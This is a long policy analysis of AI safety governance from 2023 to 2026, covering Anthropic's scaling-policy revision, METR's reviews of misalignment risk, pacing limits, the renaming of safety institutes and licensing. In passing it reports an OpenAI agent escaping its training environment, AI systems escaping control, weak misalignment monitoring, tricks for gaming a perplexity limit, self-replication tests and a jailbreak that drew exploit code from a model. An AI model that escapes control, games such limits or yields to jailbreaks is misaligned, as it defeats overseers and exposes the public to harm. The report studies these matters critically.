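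Protection against theft matters because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its safeguards. The research organisation RAND grades such protection from one to five. Level four is meant to hold against the ordinary operations of capable states, and level five against their most determined ones. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends roughly level four to all developers once AI can automate research, but for itself promises only experimental projects to improve security and thorough logging of its own AI development.

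The timing of the change to the AI research threshold looks suspicious. In its list of versions, Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with the much higher one that had previously marked the level above. However, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day.

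The gains are mainly in openness. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to give an overall judgement, state whether the benefits justify the risk, and cover unreleased models that do large-scale research on their own. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by claiming that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report.

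Anthropic's revision fits self-interest much better than it fits the certainty trough. The company kept the safeguards it had already built, added commitments to publish, and gave up the conditions that could delay a product. If distance from the originators had made conditions disappear, the easy ones should have gone as readily as the burdensome ones. The people responsible also understood the original idea well. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, co-founded Open Philanthropy and had publicly defended responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic.

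### Necessity or broken promise

Anthropic gives a different explanation that would also account for this pattern. It argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while others go on, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. By this argument, a company should drop exactly those promises that would make it fall behind.

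Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness. RAND considered it "currently not possible" for a company to reach level five without government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

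The argument about rivals is serious, but it was not new. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked all developers to pause together for much the same reason. Anthropic had chosen to promise alone, and competition was the most foreseeable thing that could make the promise hard to keep. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, conceded, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

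Williams and Freund initially viewed version 3.0 negatively but warmed to it as they studied it. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will no longer cause the same scandal. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without publishing similar reports. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the old policy gave it an incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, and that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

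Other critics cared more about the promise itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong website, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, rebuked a sceptic for not reading the "very clear" conditions for a pause. Hubinger has since said he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should answer for them. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy, and asked others to notice that he had been right to call it empty.

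"Broken promise" is a fair description of Anthropic's change to the policy. The commitment was meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt it, and staff used it to answer critics and, as Habryka notes, to justify working there. Anthropic did not break the letter of the policy, since it had always reserved the right to revise it, and it made the change before it had to choose openly between a pause and a release. In this report's terms, Anthropic diluted the idea but did not invert it, because it still tells the industry and governments that developers should meet the stricter standard. Mowshowitz fears that the next step is for any company to justify any release by pointing to a worse rival.

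### The evaluators return as reviewers

The group that proposed the promise now examines the reports that partly replaced it. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It reasoned that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have become apparent, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of the rest.

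METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

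Anthropic's willingness to allow this suggests that it wanted more than praise, but METR worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR says the changes the company prompted were minor. Still, METR had less freedom than it would have had in a compulsory review under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which promises that reviewers can publish anything that is not confidential.

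METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the evaluators' 2023 scheme, crossing a threshold was supposed to determine whether a developer could continue. Under version 3.0, crossing even the main AI research threshold calls chiefly for more reporting and outside review, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead.

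Some critics doubt that METR could enforce anything stricter. In September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to step aside. The objection is less about the quality of METR's work, which has been critical, than about what happens when a company ignores it. Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several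 organisations.

### Limits on capability, late 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow AI development collectively. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among developers that AI might soon need to slow down and that no lab could risk doing so alone. In July, more than 1,300 employees signed a one-sentence request, which SmarterX reproduces, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

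In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

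Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If that continues, OpenAI would soon reach a limit, so its proposal could slow it down. But a common limit would also keep rivals from overtaking it.

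On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the proposal into a principle. They would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improved (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. They did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

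Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thought loss was a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results and which does not affect the measured loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

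*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows how easily a company could evade such a limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to store up better training methods during a slowdown and use them all at once when it ends. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because a flawed standard would provide time and could improve.

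The 2023 idea of a pause has therefore returned, and in one respect it is closer to the open letter than to Anthropic's old policy, since both companies want developers to act together. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested an agreement to limit how fast capability grew each year in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023. By late 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*, the company presented a slowdown of the whole field as a question for further study. It has since written, in *AI policy window*, that developers need shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

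The companies, however, largely set the terms themselves. They choose the measures, publish the results and decide how much access evaluators get. OpenAI's figures come from a test set that is drawn from its own code and that nobody else can use. The purpose has also shifted. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would forbid superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists agreed that it was safe, whereas Altman and Brockman ask how far it should be allowed to exceed people at each stage.

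*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offered a stricter model, a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips to verify the cap and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, leaving developers little say in these measures.

How the companies respond to legislation will show how much they want a binding limit. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. He may have changed his mind since, or he may want only limits that companies agree among themselves.

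OpenAI has at least shown that a leading company can pause. In September, Constantin reports, one of its AI agents broke out of its closed training environment. OpenAI says it responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Its leaders made that decision themselves after the accident, without the advance threshold or the outside check that the evaluators had asked for in 2023.

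## From safety institutes to security institutes

ARC Evals, which had asked AI companies to promise a pause, also wanted outsiders to test the companies' models. Governments took up this request, and within six weeks of the group's proposal Britain and the United States had both announced public institutes to test advanced AI. Both institutes have since dropped "Safety" from their names.

### Four British names

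The British body began as an industrial project, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. It had £100 million to build British capability in large general-purpose models and spread their use in public services, and was modelled on the group that had bought Covid vaccines. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for a slower race to "God-like AI", as chair. By September he was running the Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the dangers of the most capable models. According to the cybersecurity publication Assured (2025), the entrepreneur Matt Clifford helped to design it.

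The taskforce involved both the safety community and the security services. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a deputy national security adviser. ARC Evals was among the taskforce's first partners.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Officials listed four subjects for its tests: abilities that could help someone do serious harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of human control. The institute was not a regulator, so companies chose whether to give it access, and it could not stop a release. The evaluators had wanted a bad result to have consequences, and by that standard the government had already weakened the idea before it renamed the institute.

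The next government renamed the institute on February 14, 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release, attributes the change to a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services.

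Peter Kyle gave further reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He thought that most people would expect such an institute to work on security, and that scientists should not decide political questions such as what counts as discrimination. He said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Later in the speech he warned, as the "doomsayers" had, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

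### Three American names

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. After Donald Trump returned to office, its future was uncertain. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 29, 2025) reported on a draft announcement that would have kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its duties largely the same.

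Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks he gave the center concern national security.

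NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advises it. In May 2026, NIST told The National (2026) that the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI.

By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) describe an internal cable that extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not to laws or historical records. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Bostrom had used the word for a machine far beyond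 human ability, and companies later used it for their ambitions. Federal staff must now apply it to any AI, including a program that sorts email, so the government's use of the word doesn't show that it shares Bostrom's fear or the companies' plans.

### What changed in the work

Kyle promised that the British institute's work would not change, but on the same day the government announced that it would gain a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, but said the results would go to allies and could not be made public.

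| Subject | British institute after February 2025 | American center after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept | Missing from the official task list |
| Bias | Left to other government programmes | Fairness dropped; "ideological bias" added |
| Crime | New team | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Tests of models from any country | Comparison with the systems of "adversaries" |
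| Foreign regulation | Not listed | New duty to resist "burdensome" rules |

The published tests support Kyle more than the critics who saw a sudden change of direction. The institute's first published findings, in early 2024, included racial bias in image generators. Late that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institute's most prominent tests had therefore stopped covering bias before Kyle removed it from the remit. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other work, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.

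The institute also kept working on loss of control, the subject that mattered most to the AI safety community. The press release did not mention it, but Kyle raised it in Munich and in his letter to Onwurah, where he cited Bengio's warning that danger may come "from the models themselves". In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued to study social questions, and in 2025 its researchers helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on what makes chatbots politically persuasive.

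Hogarth was only partly right when he said on the day of the renaming that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Intelligence officials had been involved since 2023, but the first taskforce was set up to help Britain build and use AI, and the founding list of tests covered effects on society.

In the United States, observers disagreed about whether the renaming mattered. The news site FedScoop judged that the center's main role would be "more or less the same". MacKenzie's article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, similarly described the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

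The first view was right about testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. A test of dangerous chemical knowledge, made with the company Scale AI, followed in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

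Carvao was right about the purpose. Lutnick limited the center to "demonstrable risks", which mostly excludes dangers nobody has yet seen, and asked it to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Many people in the safety community had wanted such an institute to prepare the way for international rules. The government reversed their idea on this point, although a rule can be burdensome and do nothing for safety.

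The center was no longer supposed to study bias, but it measured political bias in models from a rival country. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The DeepSeek models were worse at resisting attempts to misuse them, and they repeated misleading claims by the Chinese government four times as often.

Loss of control returned to American policy in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. NIST has since listed guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training. These events explain the change better than the safety community's influence does, since the administration had left the subject out of its plans and returned to it only after the reports.

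### Who sees the results

An independent tester is useful to the public only if it can publish its findings, and in this respect the American center lost more in 2026 than when it was renamed in 2025. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. The letter also pointed out that the president's June order had created a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, now has a key role in the testing, and its deputy director wants access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

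The center has also lost some of its distance from politicians. Its director was dismissed within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics worry that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs because it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

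The center still issues draft guidance, and the chemistry test is public. But it has stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, the information that a customer, a journalist or a foreign government would most want. Publishing a model's weaknesses can be dangerous, so some secrecy is reasonable. In 2024, however, British and American testers published useful summaries without giving attackers instructions.

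### The summits

While the institutes were changing their names, the international meetings that began with them were changing theirs.

| Summit | Title | Emphasis of the main declaration | Notable absences among signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Serious or catastrophic harm from frontier AI | None; the United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | China |
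| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access, growth and social benefit | None among the leading AI powers |

"Safety" disappeared from the title of the meetings after the first one. The French hosts wanted investment and public-interest projects, and the Indian hosts wanted AI to serve development. Many of the countries that joined later had never shared the concern with extinction that shaped the British agenda. In line with the theory of imaginaries, the larger group of governments made the meetings fit visions they already had.

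When Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, they were not defending the original focus on safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The British government said that the declaration did not adequately address national security or global governance. Three days after the summit ended, Kyle renamed the institute. Some journalists concluded that Britain was following Vance. The timing makes that plausible for the name, but the institute had been testing mainly for security risks since 2024.

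At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific review led by Bengio. It still covers AI safety and is now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Kyle relied on it in Munich. The network of national institutes that grew out of the Seoul meeting, however, dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

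### Safety, security and *anquan*

Engineers use "safety" and "security" for different problems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resisting deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. Its example is a message sent between two people. If random noise corrupts the message, a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, will reveal the error. But an enemy who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key to detect the change.

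By these definitions, the British institute's new name describes its work poorly. Testing whether users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards is security work, but an AI escaping human control is purely a safety problem. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent on request fits neither category fully, because nobody has attacked the system but the user means harm. Kyle was using "security" in a third sense, national security, which covers any serious threat to the country, intended or not. That sense includes loss of control, which may be why the renaming did so little to displace the safety community's main concern.

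The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"; Zhao, 2026) begins with the renaming of the British institute, because the usual Chinese translation of its name is the same before and after. Zhao, an engineer at Wuhan University, wants technical writers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word associated with guarding people and places, for security, but would leave official titles and laws unchanged.

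Zhao is concerned with engineering mistakes. Suppose a company claims that its self-driving car is safe in every hazard it has identified, but an attacker could install a fake software update that changes how the car perceives the road. This security weakness defeats the safety claim. Reviewers who have one word for both safety and security may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask how the company protects its updates. English-language research on "security-informed safety" deals with this kind of case, but a literal Chinese translation of the phrase reads something like "safety-informed safety".

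The same ambiguity affects diplomacy. In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese title uses *anquan* for "safe" and *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure", replacing a term about protection from attack with one about dependable performance. *Anquan* also covers protection from attack, so the Chinese text keeps that idea but has no separate word for it.

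The Chinese government also includes different risks under *anquan* than Kyle did under "security". China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of 2024, which has *anquan* in its Chinese title, covers faulty models, cyberattacks and the use of AI to spread propaganda that threatens a country's social system. Kyle had told his institute to stay out of questions of free speech. A Chinese official and a British one could therefore both sign a declaration on "AI safety" in good faith while disagreeing about whether it includes censoring a chatbot.

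This vagueness probably makes agreement easier, because each government can read its own priority into the text, and China and the United States have few other AI topics on which they can sign anything. It causes problems when officials try to carry out what they signed, since tests for accidental harm and tests for forbidden opinions need different experts and different definitions of failure. It also complicates document research such as the studies described earlier, because someone who counts how often Chinese officials mention "AI safety" in English versions of their speeches is partly counting translators' choices.

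### Safety revisionism

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) think that a change in the meaning of "safety" has done more serious damage. They call this process "safety revisionism" and blame the AI safety community for it as well as the companies. They both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry.

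Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr held that engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, but that society has to decide how much of that risk to accept. He thought the technologist's job in a democracy ends with the estimate. He suggested that the risk from a nuclear plant should never exceed that of ordinary life, which he put at roughly one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West stress that he separated the two roles during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that he approved of using the bomb on Japan, so rivalry did not require him to give up this view.

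No public process has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety organisations set their own, and justified lower standards by claiming that AI might cause human extinction and that America must stay ahead of China. If the stakes are that high, deploying an unreliable system early seems better than waiting for a reliable one.

They also argue that the same people borrowed terms with strict meanings and loosened them. A traditional safety case starts from an acceptable level of risk set elsewhere, but Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to set that level. In cybersecurity, a "red team" stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas AI developers use the term for trying to make a chatbot produce something harmful. At the strictest of the four levels that engineers use for protective equipment, a device may fail at most once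 in every 10,000 times it is needed. By contrast, AI companies have promised that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying how probable a failure may be.

On this account, military officials may see familiar terms and wrongly assume that the old standards still apply. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI for defence, but it tested general capabilities and then handed over to a unit for rapid experiments. Khlaaf and West compare such testing to approving an aircraft because its type of vehicle does well at puzzles. As evidence of what can follow, they cite the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. An army that rushes such systems into service for fear of losing the race also gives its enemies new weaknesses to attack, which may make it more likely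 to lose.

Khlaaf and West's argument about vocabulary is persuasive, and more exact than the usual complaint about concept creep. Their claim about causes is weaker. They show that AI companies use looser standards than nuclear engineers, but not that any military standard became looser because officials had heard warnings about extinction. American forces were using AI to analyse drone footage by 2017, when few generals were probably thinking about superintelligence. Commercial interest and rivalry with China would have produced much the same pressure.

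Khlaaf and West also treat people with opposed aims as one group. MIRI wants an international halt, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and West cite Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among those who promote the race, but in March 2025 both also argued against a government crash programme to build superintelligence first. Dario Amodei is a better example, since he did argue for keeping America ahead. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's reason, that current systems are not reliable enough, is very close to what Khlaaf and West say. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

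The best technical reply is that capability tests serve a different purpose from safety cases. A safety case needs a defined use, and a general-purpose model has none when its developer releases it. A government still needs to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and testing for that does not certify the model for battlefield use. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that capability tests can be useful when testers design them with hazards in mind. AI Now Institute (2025) went beyond the evidence in describing the British institute's work with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military use of AI, since the government had announced that work as a way to assess risks.

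Official policy has since moved some way towards what Khlaaf and West wanted. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a 2026 memorandum requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across American national security agencies. Khlaaf and West had criticised the neglect of this established military procedure. However, the officials who wrote the memorandum also wanted to avoid unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

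Khlaaf and West describe the nuclear industry's history a little too favorably. The American regulator adopted its general safety goals for reactors only in 1986, almost thirty years after the first commercial plant began supplying power. Public limits on risk often come late, and Khlaaf and West concede that they can take decades. But the nuclear industry at least had a regulator with the authority to set them. Neither AI institute has that authority, and the secrecy that came with national security makes a public decision harder, because people cannot judge how much risk to accept from a system whose test results they are not allowed to see.

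## Licensing frontier models: from proposals of 2023 to US practice in 2026

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, however alarming the test results are. A licensing requirement would give a government that power. AI safety researchers and several company heads proposed licensing in 2023, but Congress never passed a licensing law, and Donald Trump returned to office promising to leave the industry alone. In June 2026, however, his administration used export rules to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

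### What the proposals asked for

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They were concerned with highly capable general models that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out devastating cyberattacks, spread tailored disinformation or escape human control. They thought such models were hard to regulate because a dangerous ability can appear without the developer noticing, nobody can reliably prevent misuse after release, and other people can copy or steal a model.

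Under a licensing system, the government would decide before a company trains or releases a model, whereas fines come only after a company has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for deployment and for development. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, a developer could release a model widely only after showing that it met safety standards. A development licence would also cover training, because thieves might steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally. To get one, a developer might have to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before each training run. The closest precedent Anderljung and colleagues gave was the American programme for the most dangerous germs and toxins, under which laboratories must register and accept inspections.

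The tests would assess what dangerous things the model can do and how well people can control it. Outside experts would check the results, which would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. The developer would repeat the assessment if new abilities came to light.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest work, where other rules had proved inadequate, and feared that requiring them for the models of 2023 would be excessive. They wanted many interest groups to help write the rules, regulators to draw on independent expertise, and officials to be required to wait before taking jobs with companies they had supervised. They suggested that the government could subsidise small developers, since regulation tends to strengthen leading firms. They did not say which agency should be responsible.

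Sam Altman had put a simpler version to the US Senate two months earlier, at a hearing recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would impose, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would confirm the results. When another senator compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy. He was less definite in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and a company that only has to register a model does not need permission to release it.

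The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the head of RAND also told the Senate that the country needed licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a proposed framework for a law. But Blumenthal warned the witnesses that unless a new agency had enough money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

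### Who would gain from a licence

The main objection to licensing was that it would favor the companies asking for it. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They saw licensing as a form of non-proliferation, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons in few hands, and argued that it "only benefits incumbents". A large company can pay for lawyers, tests and audits that a new one cannot afford. Licensing also becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, because more people can build a model of any given ability without permission.

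Open-source developers had another reason to worry, because a licence might require them to monitor or recall their models, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Some supporters of licensing wanted to stop such releases. The head of RAND told senators that the most capable models should not be "freely shared around the world".

Altman told the Senate that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders, and that a rule should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Asked about the concentration of power, he said that having few companies at the frontier had a benefit, since there were fewer to watch. Both remarks are sensible, but the second concedes much of the critics' point. *Frontier AI Regulation* also supports that point, since seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations. The safety community and the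 companies it wanted to license therefore developed the proposal together, though this does not show that the seven wanted protection from rivals.

If Altman's aim was to keep out competitors, he did not pursue it for long. In May 2025 he told the Senate that America needed regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier request for a licensing agency.

### From Mythos to the order of June 2

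In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became worried about what such a model could do to banks, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concern seriously.

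The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. On June 2 Trump signed an almost identical text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials would work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

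Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An order alone could hardly have created such a requirement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the president would have needed a new law or an existing statute that gave him the power.

### An export rule as a release permit

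On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either version, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026).

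Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

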